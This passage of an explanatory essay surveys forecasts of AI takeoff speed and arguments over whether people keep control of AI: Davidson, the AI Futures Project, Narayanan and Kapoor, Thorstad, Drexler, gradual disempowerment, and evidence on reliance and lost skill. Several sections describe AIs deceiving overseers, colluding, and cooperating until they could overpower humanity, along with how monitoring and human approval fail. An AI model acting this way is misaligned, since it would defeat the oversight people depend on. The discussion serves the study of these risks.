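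The period in the second row is longer because it starts earlier, since AI should reach 20% of AI research before it reaches 20% of the economy. Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

Davidson's forecast of when this would happen is out of date. According to the AI Futures Project, his settings for the model put AGI around 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

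The estimated chance of a short takeoff is higher if AGI arrives early. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, that is twelvefold growth a year, which from the 10^24 operations typical of 2022 would reach about 3 × 10^30 by 2028. For anyone who expects AGI around then, the relevant row of the table is the last, which gives a 40% chance of a takeoff of under a year, rather than the first, which gives 25%.

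The model's conclusions depend on assumptions about bottlenecks. Most of the settings Alexander tried changed the date of the acceleration but did not remove it. It disappeared if adding more researchers hardly helped, or if progress had to wait for a few tasks that AI couldn't do. Alexander thought that preventing the acceleration would take values that don't match ordinary economic experience, but that experience doesn't include an economy with a hundred million digital researchers. The model also assumes that more effective compute brings steadily more ability, so it can show how fast continuous progress could be but not that progress will be continuous.

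### How smooth progress becomes fast

Change would be fast mainly because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, Davidson explains in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A company that has just trained a model can therefore run a huge number of copies on the same chips.

Davidson's example is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Outsiders estimate that training it took 3 × 10^25 operations, or about 3 × 10^18 a second over four months. Producing one token, a short piece of text, takes roughly 10^12 operations, so the chips used for training could produce three million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each task, the model could work on 300,000 tasks at once.

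Davidson then imagines successors that each have ten times as many parameters and learn from ten times as much data. Training each one takes a hundred times as much computing, but running it takes only ten times as much, so the number of simultaneous tasks grows tenfold per generation. Two generations after GPT-4, about 30 million tasks could run at once. If that model did research as well as an average OpenAI researcher, a staff of hundreds would become tens of millions. The model might be only slightly better than the one before it, but the amount of research would increase abruptly. Davidson expects this increase to take AI from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year.

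This assumes that the extra researchers have something useful to do. Tens of millions of them would still have to share the company's chips for experiments, and many would duplicate one another's work. But a large effect would not require all of them, and less capable AIs would already have sped up research.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, compares the views by what each implies for physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028. In the classic fast takeoff, software improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes, and then a superintelligence makes centuries of progress in months or even days. In the "slow" version, AI must also automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain before progress takes off. People would see more of it coming,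 but the world would become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect neither version, because they think automated science would only modestly speed up research or keep it from slowing down.

### Four routes beyond AGI

Davidson's model follows mainly one kind of progress, in which more effective compute makes AI more able. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time and reinforce one another:

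- **Scaling.** Developers train larger models on more data and run more copies of them for longer. Progress on this route is the easiest to forecast, since there are past trends to extend, but good human-written text may run out later this decade.
- **New paradigms.** Researchers replace the present approach, perhaps with a different architecture or a new way of learning. Nobody can forecast this reliably.
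- **Collectives.** Many AGIs organise themselves, or people organise them, into something like an automated company or market that can solve problems none of its members could. Researchers don't yet know how much a group of near-identical copies gains from working together.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI improves its own code and chips, produces better training data, or divides work among specialists in ways that free resources for more improvement. This could accelerate sharply or soon run out, for instance if nobody can evaluate new systems as fast as AI can produce them.

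Scaling is the only route that gives much direct support for continuity. A new paradigm could produce the kind of jump that Christiano considers unlikely. The collective route makes it hard to find a single dividing line between AGI and superintelligence, because an organisation of AIs can grow one member at a time.

The DeepMind group concludes that AI progress might keep accelerating, and that "a series of transformative societal changes" may then describe the result better than a single step when AGI arrives. Falling costs alone could bring about some of these changes. The group conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now, even if the best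 AI never improved. Institutions would have to adjust to one major change while the next was already under way.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the most closely followed takeoff forecasts. It divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. An "automated coder" can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A "superhuman AI researcher" makes the company's human researchers unnecessary too. A "top-expert-dominating AI" at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes last, when the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

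In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, with Eli Lifland's settings, gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's overall estimates were somewhat higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out automated chip research and production. These figures are close to Davidson's but cover a different part of AI development. Davidson's forecast runs from when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it reaches human level, while this one runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

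In the model, "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is the main driver of progress once coding is automated. In the median case, better taste alone is not enough for an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. The outcomes range from a takeoff that takes months to one that stalls until companies build more computing power.

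In August 2026 the group updated its model to account for the fact that a company has to retrain its AI before a better algorithm helps much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that this change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its three authors, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months.

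Forecasters have changed their dates more than their estimates of how long the transition will take. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year. This implies that the step between the two could well take only months.

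Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes that step. METR's estimate concerns AI research, where AI can learn from plentiful data and quick experiments. Other fields may lack such data, and excelling at AI research does not by itself provide it. This is a good reason not to treat one company's acceleration as evidence about every kind of work. But a lack of data in other fields would delay superintelligence more than it would delay the end of human work in AI research, and the end of that work is enough to put pressure on human management.

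The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Since August the group has described them as forecasts of what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore estimate how much time people would have without a deliberate slowdown, not whether one will happen.

### Warnings, helpers and time

Continuous progress would give human managers two advantages that a sudden jump would not. They would see warning signs, such as clumsy deception or unauthorised actions by AIs too weak to do lasting damage. They could also use each generation of AI to test and monitor the next, which would be only a little more capable than its overseer. Davidson argues on Planned Obsolescence that if AI progresses slowly from expert level to overwhelming superiority, people could use very competent AIs to help make stronger ones safe.

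Both advantages shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose a company needs six months to learn how to oversee a new generation of AI. It has time to spare if a generation arrives every year, but if one arrives every month, six more will have appeared by the time it finishes with the first. AI can speed up the checking too, but then people have to trust the AI that does it.

The public might also miss many of the warnings. Davidson notes that a laboratory may prefer to use its best AIs for research rather than sell them, so the most revealing systems could stay inside the company. If AI is safe to deploy, Davidson weakly expects its use across the economy to take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%, even though the ability arrives in about three. Regulation, resistance from workers and caution would slow adoption. People outside AI companies could therefore see slow change while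 AI's abilities moved further ahead of its use.

That gap is one reason why a smooth rise in ability could still end in an abrupt loss of control. Davidson expects the effects of AI to lag behind its abilities only if AIs go along with human decisions about where to use them. If their goals conflict with people's, their influence could leap when they first realise that together they could overpower humanity, and try. An AI's chance of success might rise from 40% to 50% to 60% over successive generations, and it might keep cooperating until the chance reached 90%.

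Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about untested conditions therefore applies to smooth progress too. Gradual progress is still safer than a jump if some AIs misjudge their chances and act too early, and if people have the time and will to respond.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover that soon would come before world output had doubled in four years, so the economic signal Christiano once proposed would never appear. In 2023, Davidson suggested that companies make specific, verifiable commitments to pause before AI reaches expert level at research, because by then they will be very tempted to use it to speed up their own progress.

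## The case for slow change under lasting human control

Some researchers think AI will transform society over decades, rather than in a sudden break or a few years of very rapid change, and that people will go on managing it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They argue that AI is a tool, that it will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

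Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, and they say they don't know what would come after that.

### Invention, application and adoption

The essay divides technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods could improve suddenly, but they expect the economic effects to be gradual because those effects depend on the slower stages.

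Proponents of slow change cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to hire and train workers differently. Generative AI had a similar start. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

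Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in spotting a case before the doctor does. AI also learns slowly from experience in such fields. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because each round of testing could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

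Some observers still saw this pattern late in 2026. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But slow adoption so far is weak evidence about what comes next. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. The models of fast, continuous change also predict a long period in which AI barely shows up in economic statistics.

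### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a rapid rise in AI's abilities wouldn't by itself end human control, because capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe a loss of control as happening in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power lets them escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful AIs the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably grow indefinitely, but they would prevent the first step by restricting what the systems can reach and do. Narayanan presented the argument in October 2026 on an episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

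Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people working alone. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors and owe their greater power to knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to the program's speed and think that few important tasks resemble chess. They believe that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit.

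This leads to a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a graph from the forecasting site Metaculus on which AI was still well short of professional forecasters as of May 2026. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, then reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots on the site's questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, and would be expected if both teams had come near the limit that chance sets on accuracy. If the bots go on to build a clear lead, the prediction will have failed.

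### People who specify and control

As AI does more of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying what they want and controlling the systems that produce it. Factories have already gone through such a change. Most work before the Industrial Revolution was manual labour, while many factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They expect market forces to drive most of the shift, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They point out that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's lax self-driving unit.

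Control does not have to mean that a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such approval wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. The numbers soon become hopeless. Suppose a reviewer can check 1,000 actions a day and an AI system takes 100,000, ten of them harmful. Checking at random, the reviewer will find one harmful action about every ten days, after the system has taken a hundred. The essay prefers methods that don't depend on seeing everything:

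- audits before and after release
- monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour departs from what is expected
- circuit breakers that stop a system automatically
- access to only the data and tools that a task requires
- actions that people can reverse
- simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones.

The essay treats deception by AI as an engineering problem. A system will have to perform reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a deceptive system might pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AIs to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the AI, such as stronger cybersecurity. Those defences would still have to work against a system more capable than any before it. But if organisations widen a system's access in small steps,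 each new test differs less from the last.

### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

Much of this would hold even if AI research sped up a great deal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that it could speed up enough for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. The hypothesis he rejects makes three claims:

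1. Self-improving AI systems will increase their own general intelligence.
2. This growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will last.
3. It will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls their future.

Thorstad focuses on the second claim. These examples from his paper show that even growth that sounds fast can be too slow for an explosion.

| Pattern of growth | Time for intelligence to grow a thousandfold |
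|---|---|
| 2% a year | Almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Bostrom's explosive model | 17.9 months, with infinite intelligence at 18 months |

He first objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a period of rapid growth isn't enough. In 1960, for example, researchers extrapolated world population growth and got an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

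The second is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

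The third objection is that bottlenecks, the parts of the work AI can't speed up, will limit the pace of the whole. The fourth is that there are physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

The fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Across chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains in performance. But this objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Linear growth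 in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Thorstad then addresses two well-known arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and cites how much more Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last. In his explosive model, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as AI improves. He supports this with the steady improvement of computers, which he supposes took roughly constant effort. But the effort rose enormously, so recalcitrance was rising too.

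These are good reasons to doubt growth over many orders of magnitude, but human management could end long before that. Thorstad himself says declining research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A fairly short jump past the best human researchers might make people unnecessary in AI research. The chip industry also kept its pace for four decades by adding researchers, and AI companies could add AI researchers far faster by running more copies of them.

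### Superhuman ability without a superhuman agent

Even very rapid progress might leave people in charge if it didn't produce a single powerful agent. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that superhuman ability could come as many separate services, each with a limited task. In his example, a superhuman translator might know a great deal about psychology, history and engineering, but its task is to turn one text into another, which doesn't require it to form plans for the world.

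Drexler calls this proposal comprehensive AI services. Together, the services can do whatever a general agent could, because one of them develops new services. AI still speeds up AI research as it takes over more of the tasks, but the improvement happens across a system of research tools, so no AI has to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks basic research on algorithms could run fast with little human guidance, because it produces only components. People would concentrate on applications, where their guidance is part of making what customers want.

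Drexler therefore supports lasting human control but not slow change. In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he expects AI to break through many apparent bottlenecks and bypass inflexible organisations, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to slow it down. He wants people to run superhuman AI the way institutions already run large projects. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems would carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and further systems would monitor the results. To prevent the systems from colluding, designers would give them opposing roles and different training, and limit how they communicate.

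Drexler also argued in 2019 that general agents would offer no compelling value over a set of services. The market has not supported this claim, since AI companies now sell general-purpose agents, although those agents still work on tasks that people assign. But a company that uses copies of one model to propose, criticise and monitor loses much of the diversity meant to prevent collusion. Drexler acknowledges that services reduce the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that they could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

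### What a panel of forecasters expected in spring 2026

Surveys of specialists give some support to the view that change will be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

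The survey asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
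- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, and the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

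These dates are not forecasts of when people will stop managing AI. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that proved hard to automate would delay AGI even if AI had replaced AI researchers years before. The panellists were also predicting when the panel would agree that AI had met the definition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised an earlier question from the same panel because predicting what panellists will say is different from predicting what will happen. Someone who expected AI to qualify in 2040 could reasonably answer 2045 if they expected the other panellists to take five years to accept it.

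The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before that autumn's results in mathematics. In 2025 its median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That happened in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Another forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. The experts' median for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when polling began. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes.

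Forecasters were already moving towards earlier dates before this. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that everyone it tracked who revised an AGI forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The panel would probably give earlier dates if it answered again now. It is harder to say how much earlier, because a mathematical proof is weak evidence about the occupation that will be hardest to automate.

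### Fast research inside a slow economy

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not slow AI research inside AI companies. A company's own researchers can use a new model as soon as training ends, and a computer can quickly check the results of many research tasks. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that AI researchers and software engineers were having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising.

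The 2025 essay argues in response that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so the speed of research matters less. It also predicts that AI will take over AI research gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports another reply, that a self-improving AI would have to spread through the economy like any other, and that people were slow to adopt even the reasoning models they already had.

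These replies apply better to the wider economy than to AI research. An AI system that a company uses to build its successor is already deployed. People could stop managing that research, which shapes every later system, while most other workplaces have hardly changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor have given this possibility more weight in 2026. In the keynote, Narayanan said that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving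 quickly, but society to change only as fast as people and organisations can.

Their main evidence against an imminent explosion is a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and on open-ended ones. The year's mathematical results fit this account, since formal proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. When the group had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But these are first results, and the group plans to repeat the experiment with better models. AI may also be able to speed up research without writing a good paper, because much of the work of improving a model consists of raising a measurable score, which is the kind of task AI already does well.

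### Who actually decides

A person can remain formally in charge without deciding anything, a state some researchers call a decision handoff. One participant in the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* doubts that a world in which chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI should be called "normal". Those executives would still hold their posts and sign the documents.

Controlling AI may not remain human work either. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reports having heard no reason why AI couldn't do everything a person can, "including manage other AIs". A developer could pay managers to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. If that worked, AI could automate the new jobs in specifying and controlling AI as well as the old ones.

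Defenders of the normal view can point out that this has not happened yet. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 from start to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI handle larger tasks by itself, but they also expect the resulting loss of control to cause enough trouble to hold companies back, and regulation to help where the market fails.

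That check works best when failures are visible and people can trace them to their cause, as with a car crash. The essay itself describes social media as a case where it failed. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, companies had little reason to change them, and regulators were slow to act. If an AI ran a company profitably, its human directors might have just as little reason to intervene, even if they understood less each year about why it made its choices.

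## The case that human control fades without an end date

Some researchers think whole societies, not only companies, could end up with people in charge only in name. People would hand over one task after another to AI, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer change the direction of events. Nobody would seize power, and no particular day would mark the end of human control.

### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

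The main statement of this view is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and consent. Each time AI replaces people in some role, those people lose a means of influence. Their scenario does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AIs to take over.

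Workers have influence over the economy because they can refuse to work, and consumers have it because they spend their wages. If AI does the work for less, people lose their influence as workers and, as wages fall, much of their influence as consumers. Competition may then push companies to leave investment decisions to AI as well.

Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and administration, so a ruler who loses public support risks strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who won't cooperate. If AI did the administrative work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore the public more safely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the result as a state that is effective but has lost its means of democratic participation.

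*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to rentier states, which rely on income from oil rather than on their citizens' work. The paper goes too far when it includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. A government with oil money can share it but faces less pressure to do so, so the paper recommends passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to pass one.

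Culture has had a different safeguard. Ideas that stopped people from working or surviving tended to die out, because groups that adopted them fell behind. That safeguard disappears once a group can prosper without human work. AI would also produce more of what people read, watch and talk to, giving it a growing influence on what they want.

Losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. One such loop might run as follows:

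1. Companies replace staff with AI, and wages fall.
2. The government comes to depend on AI companies for revenue, so it passes laws that suit them.
3. The new laws make it easier to replace more staff, and perhaps let AIs own property.
4. AI-written news and entertainment make the change seem normal, and people who profit from it have reasons to agree.
5. Voters ask for fewer limits, and companies replace the next group of workers against less resistance.

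### A slow failure that can end suddenly

Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019), the first half of which is about goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since votes are easy to count, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Powerful AI would therefore make people much better at pursuing what they can measure, but help them much less with what they actually care about.

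In one of Christiano's examples, an AI whose task is to reduce complaints about the police and make the public feel safe may do best by suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. At first, people would notice such problems and correct the measures of success. As the systems grew more complex, people would no longer be able to work out the corrections, and AI would take over that job too, guided by yet another measure. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer. Informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano concludes that there may be no "discrete point" at which most people recognise the failure.

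The second half of the essay describes how this could end abruptly. Training favours AIs that perform well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. Such AIs would cooperate for as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail, which would put others in conditions they had never met in training and make them fail too. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking AIs would have no reason to keep cooperating.

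Human control could also end without visible destruction. A general might give an order to a largely automated army and find that the order has no effect.

The gradual loss of control matters because people's dependence on AI is hard to see while everything works. Suppose engineers could once run a power grid by hand for a week, later for only a day, and finally not at all. The grid would work equally well until someone needed to run it by hand. Christiano adds that people who fix small failures well may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course.

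A slow loss of control needs time, though. Christiano wrote that faster AI progress makes wide use of AI before a catastrophe less likely, and that in a fast takeoff the same problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory. If progress is very rapid, as he now expects, the first half of his story is therefore less likely.

### A manager who approves too quickly

Human control can fade while every visible result looks fine. For example, a bank manager might have about 33 hours a week to review an AI's loan recommendations. Each year the number of recommendations doubles, and the share that are bad halves because the AI improves. The manager has less time for each recommendation and gradually loses the habit of assessing loans independently.

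| Year | Recommendations a week | Minutes for each | Bad ones a week | Share of bad ones the manager catches | Bad loans approved per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5 | 4 | 5% | 0.5 |

By the fourth year the bank makes fewer mistakes per loan than it did in the first, so its figures give no cause for alarm. But the manager, who used to stop about three bad loans a week, now stops one every five weeks. If the AI began to favour loans that look good this quarter and fail later, the manager would probably miss it. Going back to spending 20 minutes on each loan would take eight managers a total of 267 hours a week, and recent recruits would never have judged a loan without AI.

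Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check them. In a more informative test, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website that covered Anthropic's results. They caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

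The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so many of them may be saving their attention for larger choices. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a related pattern in another Anthropic study. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The bank manager might likewise do better to set the lending policy and examine a few loans thoroughly, but this keeps the manager in control only if he or she can still tell a good policy from a bad one.

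### Evidence on reliance and lost skill

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews much of it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The size of the effect could be quite different in hospitals, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient's health depended on the answers in the experiment.

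Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Some received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment, bad advice did about as much harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

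These studies measure mistakes people make while using AI. The best-known evidence on whether people get worse at working without it after using it comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths and in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Sánchez calls this an early signal, because the season or the mix of patients might also explain the drop.

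A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

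The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are consistent with anything from about 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish estimate is 31% lower odds, and its margin of error overlaps this range. The AI also didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

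Learners seem more vulnerable than experts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice than students who never had it, but did worse than them once the AI was taken away. An AI tutor with built-in guidance largely prevented this harm. The paper also describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that the 52 participants were novices, and that those with AI were worse at reading and debugging code and were not significantly faster.

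People may also fail to notice that they have learned nothing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage once it was gone. Among 97 participants, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Yet people who had used the AI rated their own success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group did. Participants who often reasoned aloud to the AI did gain an advantage, of 1.78 discs a game over people who had never had it.

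Other findings are weaker evidence than they may seem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that logic puzzle players who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, but weaker players may have asked for help more often. Surveys also link heavy AI use with poorer critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, they don't establish that anyone's skills declined.

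*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for lost skill as thin and reports that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. It treats aviation as the best-established precedent. Automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened the abilities a person needs to overrule an AI: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

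### Whether owners and voters would let it happen

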